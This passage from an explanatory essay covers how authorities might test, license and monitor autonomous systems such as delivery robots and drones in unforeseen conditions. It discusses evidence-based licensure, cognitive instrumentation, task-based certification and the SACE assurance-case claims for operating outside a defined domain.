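Judging behaviour after the event leaves room for leniency, especially if the judges work for the manufacturer. Suppose that of 40 surprise runs, 20 have clearly good results, 8 have clearly bad results and 12 are arguable. A strict judge would pass 50 per cent of the runs and a lenient one 80 per cent. Publishing both figures would be more honest than publishing only one.

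Tate and colleagues accept that testers will sometimes have to score behaviour in hindsight. They use the term *normative oracle* for a test oracle that scores how desirable an observed behaviour is. Judges can limit leniency by agreeing before the runs on a list of bad outcomes, such as getting stuck on rough ground.

### Causes that don't last

A robot may cope with a surprise because of something that won't be there next time, such as a helpful passer-by or a new battery. Software updates can unintentionally remove whatever helped it cope. Systems that learn in service change continually, so Tate and colleagues want authorities to retest them periodically, after particular events, or both. If the retest supports a narrower range of uses than before, the operator may be able to reset the system to the state in which it entered service.

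A cause can also persist without being any help, as the landing precaution that saved Ingenuity's sixth flight did on its last.

Good recovery can hide a growing problem. Tate and colleagues mention a fault in the Boeing 787's ADS-B equipment, which broadcasts an aircraft's position. During development, engineers turned a check for misaligned data packets into a routine that corrected the misalignment. They set no standard for the routine and did not monitor it in testing, so they didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. Similarly, if a delivery robot corrects skids without reporting them, worn tyres could go unnoticed until it meets a skid it can't correct.

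### Evidence-based licensure

One reply to these objections is to rely less on outcomes and more on why they occurred. Under *evidence-based licensure*, the scheme that Tate and colleagues propose, an authority permits a system to carry out particular missions in particular environments under a particular plan of operation. Each permission depends on a set of dependability cases. A dependability case is an assurance case extended from safety to matters such as security and effectiveness. It contains:

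- **A claim:** for example, the aircraft will not crash into obstacles. Lower-level claims may support it, such as that the aircraft can detect buildings in flight.
- **Evidence:** how the developers built the system, what they have proved about it, and how it has behaved in tests and in service.
- **An argument:** why the evidence supports the claim.

The model is a driving licence, which permits someone to drive certain vehicles for certain purposes but isn't meant to prove that they are safe. A short road test can be enough for a person because the examiner already knows a great deal about people. For example, someone who stops for a child will almost certainly stop for a child in a costume. Porter and colleagues warn that assumptions based on human common sense may not hold for machines, and that systems can differ completely in how they make decisions. A licence for a machine therefore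 needs evidence of abilities that an examiner could take for granted in a human.

*Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) argues that certifiers can be confident about situations that nobody tested if records of a system's internal decisions show that it consistently acts for the right reasons. A vehicle that hits a tree may have failed to see it, failed to recognise it as a tree, or failed to represent trees as impassable. It may also have known all this and planned a bad path, or hit the tree to avoid something worse. These five cases look the same from outside, so testers need instruments that record the system's internal decisions. Another of Tate's briefings, *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (2019), also says that the reasons "extrapolate to situations that will not be explicitly tested".

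An internal record of why a system behaved well is better evidence of dependability than a count of its successes, because it gives direct evidence about which surprises are alike to the system and whether the cause of the good behaviour will last. A delivery robot that turns back from a flood because it has measured the depth of the water should also turn back from muddy water or from a flood at night, but one that turns back because the water reflects the sky may not.

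The principle works less well when the mission changes. A robot carrying a book acts for a good reason if it turns back to protect its cargo from water. If it is carrying insulin, turning back for the same reason could leave the patient without medicine, when a sealed box might have survived the trip. Sparrow and colleagues note that what a system needs to represent about the world depends heavily on its mission. So a reason that testers approved for parcels may extrapolate badly to new cargoes, even if it extrapolates well to new streets.

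Licensure is also still largely a research programme. Tate and colleagues admit that they can't say in advance how to carry out every step, and that practice in 2016 was insufficient for fielding systems that learn. The missing pieces they list include methods for turning ordinary-language requirements into models of good behaviour that a computer can run, and for assessing how much confidence a body of evidence justifies.

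### Whether anyone can measure the reasons of a learned component

*Cognitive instrumentation* means recording a system's perception, reasoning and planning during tests. It is easiest when engineers have built these functions as separate modules. Testers can then compare the perception module's output with what was really there, and check whether the planner chose sensibly given that output.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing a road at night. Before the investigation had finished, Sparrow and colleagues wrote that the car might have mistaken her for a harmless object, misjudged where she was, predicted that she would be out of the way in time, or left the response to the safety driver. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian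 or predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which a record of the car's speed and position alone would not have revealed.

The comparison is difficult even with separate modules. Sparrow and colleagues point out that a machine's internal model of the world usually looks nothing like a person's, so testers may struggle to translate it into terms they can check. The model can also be accurate but incomplete. A vehicle might correctly measure how well its wheels grip the road and still brake badly on ice because it has no information about temperature. The American security think tank CNAS (2025) also cautions that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance.

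A network that turns camera images straight into steering commands, such as NVIDIA's PilotNet, offers even less to inspect. Tate describes an analysis of which parts of each image most affected PilotNet's steering. The network gave almost no weight to the road surface and responded mainly to features that mark where the road ends. This is encouraging, because those features seem a sensible basis for steering. But a map of influential pixels does not show whether the network responds to the edge itself or to something that usually accompanies it. Porter and colleagues' car would probably produce a similar map on ordinary roads until it reached the cliff.

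Experiments on learned components give little support for strong claims. The internal-value monitor on Dario and colleagues' runway detector missed most errors, and one SAFECAST detector did worse than always predicting failure. These results suggest that internal values are hard to use even for predicting errors, which is simpler than explaining them. They don't refute Tate's argument, because neither study tried to explain the errors. The Department of Defense recommends cognitive instrumentation but concedes that it may not make AI components understandable and that few resources for it exist.

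Testers can sometimes find out why a system behaves as it does without looking inside it. In a simulator, they can move the road's edge without moving the rise in the ground, then move the rise without moving the edge. If the car follows the edge in both cases, they have good evidence that it uses the edge. Porter and colleagues recommend building an explicit model of what drives a system's decisions and testing its predictions. Such testing is slower than reading a log, and testers can only try the cues they think of, but it works for any component whose inputs they can control. For now it looks like the more reliable of the two methods for learned components.

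Mathematical proof is another way to examine how a program makes decisions. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues see formal methods as an important source of evidence for licensure, since a proof can cover every state of a model, but they accept that these methods may not be enough for the most complex adaptive systems. Where proof fails, they suggest run-time monitors, which must also be verified.

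### Widening permission step by step

An authority can decide in stages whether a system can handle surprises. Tate and colleagues imagine a reconnaissance drone that struggles in high winds and near tall obstacles. The drone might first get a licence for light winds over flat ground, then separate licences for stronger winds and for obstructed ground, but not for both together. A general licence would come last. The separate licences do not justify the general one, because gusts between buildings can push the drone into a wall even if it copes with strong wind in the open and with buildings on a calm day.

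The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook applies the same idea to tasks, in what it calls *task-based certification*. Testers assess whether a system can perform a whole task in realistic scenarios, instead of passing or failing it on individual requirements. They break the task into smaller ones and measure results such as accuracy, time and safety. The system can then enter service for the tasks it can perform well, and its developers add others later, much as a person gains qualifications during training. The guidebook acknowledges that judging complex decisions involves some subjectivity and that realistic scenarios take a lot of work.

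The delivery robot would need separate certificates to carry parcels and to carry medicine. This would have caught the dispatcher's request for insulin, because somebody would have had to notice that the robot had no certificate for medicine. The scheme is less useful when something unexpected happens during a task the robot is certified to do.

Porter and colleagues suggest a way to collect evidence about a riskier task before permitting a system to do it. They compare the system with a medical resident. Developers train it in every skill, but it enters service with only its least risky capability, under supervision, and records what it would have done with the others. A robot limited to dry streets could record at each flood whether it would have gone through, gone round or turned back, and a supervisor could compare this with what a good courier did. The weakness is that the robot never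 carries out these choices, so nobody sees their consequences. It might record a sensible first move but have handled the next five badly if it had entered the water.

Monitoring continues after the system enters service. In Tate and colleagues' scheme, results from the field can support a wider licence, and a growing gap between a system's decisions and the model of good behaviour can trigger a recall. Monitoring in service is valuable because real use exposes the system to surprises that no evaluator thought of, but the first evidence of a weakness may be an accident. Sparrow and colleagues add that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. An operator can limit this risk by releasing a new version to ten robots before a thousand. But if a type of surprise occurs once in 10,000 deliveries, ten robots making 20 deliveries a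 day each will take about 50 days on average to encounter it.

### SACE's separate claim for operation outside the domain

Somebody has to assemble all this evidence into an argument that others can examine. An assurance case does this, and the York guidance, SACE, provides a template. At the top is a claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Hawkins and colleagues divide this into two claims. G1 is that the system is sufficiently safe within its defined operating context. G7 is that it remains so outside that context. G7 in turn rests on three claims:

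| Claim | What the developer must show | What it might mean for the flooded robot |
|---|---|---|
| G7.1 | The system is aware when it is leaving its domain | It detects water deeper than its limit |
| G7.2 | It carries out a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe outside | It reverses to dry ground and reports its position |
| G7.3 | It remains safe while crossing the boundary in either direction | It doesn't swerve into traffic as it turns |

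Separating G1 from G7 matters because a developer with ten million incident-free deliveries on dry pavements has strong evidence for G1 and might treat it as evidence for the whole argument. In SACE's structure, those deliveries are almost no evidence for G7, and a reviewer can easily see if the second half of the argument has little support.

G7 is also hard to support as it stands. It is a claim about every condition outside the context, but Hawkins and colleagues admit that the analysis behind it covers only the conditions somebody can imagine.

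A developer could close this gap by narrowing the claim to the conditions the analysts listed. That would be accurate, but the argument would again leave out the unlisted conditions. The developer could instead choose a strategy that doesn't depend on the cause. Reversing to the last dry pavement works for a burst main, a tanker spill or anything else ahead, provided the way back is still clear and the robot can still drive. The argument then depends on those two conditions instead of a complete list of hazards.

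The SACE guidance is right to admit this limit, and it requires analysts to record their assumptions about outside conditions. But it covers only work done before deployment, so someone else has to check those assumptions once the system is in service. It also relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe", including whose safety counts.

### Three positions on relying on a system under surprise

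People who accept most of these points can still disagree about what to do.

The first option is to keep the robot within conditions its engineers understand and give it a simple, verified fallback for anything else. Much current regulation of automated driving follows this approach. Its great advantage is that people only have to trust the robot to stop in a flood, not to work out how to handle one. But the fallback also has to work in unexpected situations. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian while carrying out its fallback, and Waymo's cars blocked junctions while waiting for help. Some systems have no safe way to stop, and even a perfect fallback may leave the task undone.

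A second group would accept that developers can demonstrate resilience. They would test systems on withheld surprises, look for the reasons behind the results, and widen permissions as evidence accumulates. Tate and colleagues come closest to this view, although they also want strict limits on each licence. Of the three approaches, only this one gives people grounds to expect a system to finish its task in conditions nobody specified. However, it depends on future surprises resembling those in the tests, and on still-immature measurements of learned components.

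Others would refuse to rely on a system when neither a fallback nor a demonstration is good enough. The Department of Defense recommends withholding certificates for tasks where there isn't enough proof that a system is trustworthy. Refusal can be the only honest answer, though it is sometimes described as timid. But somebody or something else then has to do the task. If the only human courier would have to drive through the flood, refusing to use the robot moves the danger to a person. The dispatcher could also use the robot without relying on it, by sending it with the insulin while a pharmacist on the dry side of town keeps a second dose ready.

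### The evidence that divides them

How much harm a failure would do settles part of the disagreement. Suppose that one insulin trip in 100 includes a surprise, that the robot fails in a fraction *f* of surprises, and that each trip it makes saves the cost of one courier. If a failed trip does as much harm as *H* courier trips cost, the robot is worth using when

0.01 × *f* × *H* < 1, or *f* < 100/*H*.

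The 3/*n* rule then gives the number of surprises the robot would have to handle without a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence:

| Harm from one failure (*H*) | Highest tolerable failure rate in surprises | Surprises needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (a ruined parcel) | No limit | None |
| 1,000 (a spoiled dose that the pharmacy can replace in time) | 10% | About 30 |
| 1,000,000 (a death) | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

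These prices are invented, and many people would refuse to set one on a death. In the middle row, the obstacle is getting a fair sample of later surprises, since an evaluator could stage 30 tests in a few weeks. In the last row, the number of tests is also a serious obstacle, which is a strong reason to protect pedestrians with a verified monitor regardless of the robot's record. An operator can reasonably take different positions on different harms from the same robot.

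The rest of the disagreement is about facts that people could investigate. Advocates of confinement need evidence that a safe fallback exists and that it works in real incidents, including those where the system has misread the situation. An operator could review every fallback in a year of service and count how many ended safely and how many left somebody without something they needed.

Advocates of demonstration need evidence that coping with one surprise predicts coping with a different one. Two teams of evaluators could independently devise sets of surprises, then test the same twenty robot designs on both. If the designs that do well on the first set also do well on the second, resilience is at least partly a general property and developers can demonstrate it. To test Tate's argument, the evaluators could ask one group of experts to predict the second set of results from the first scores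 alone, and another group to predict them from the scores and the internal records. If the records don't improve the predictions, they aren't yet useful evidence for a licence. If the scores don't predict the results either, the town should use a courier instead of a robot to deliver the insulin.
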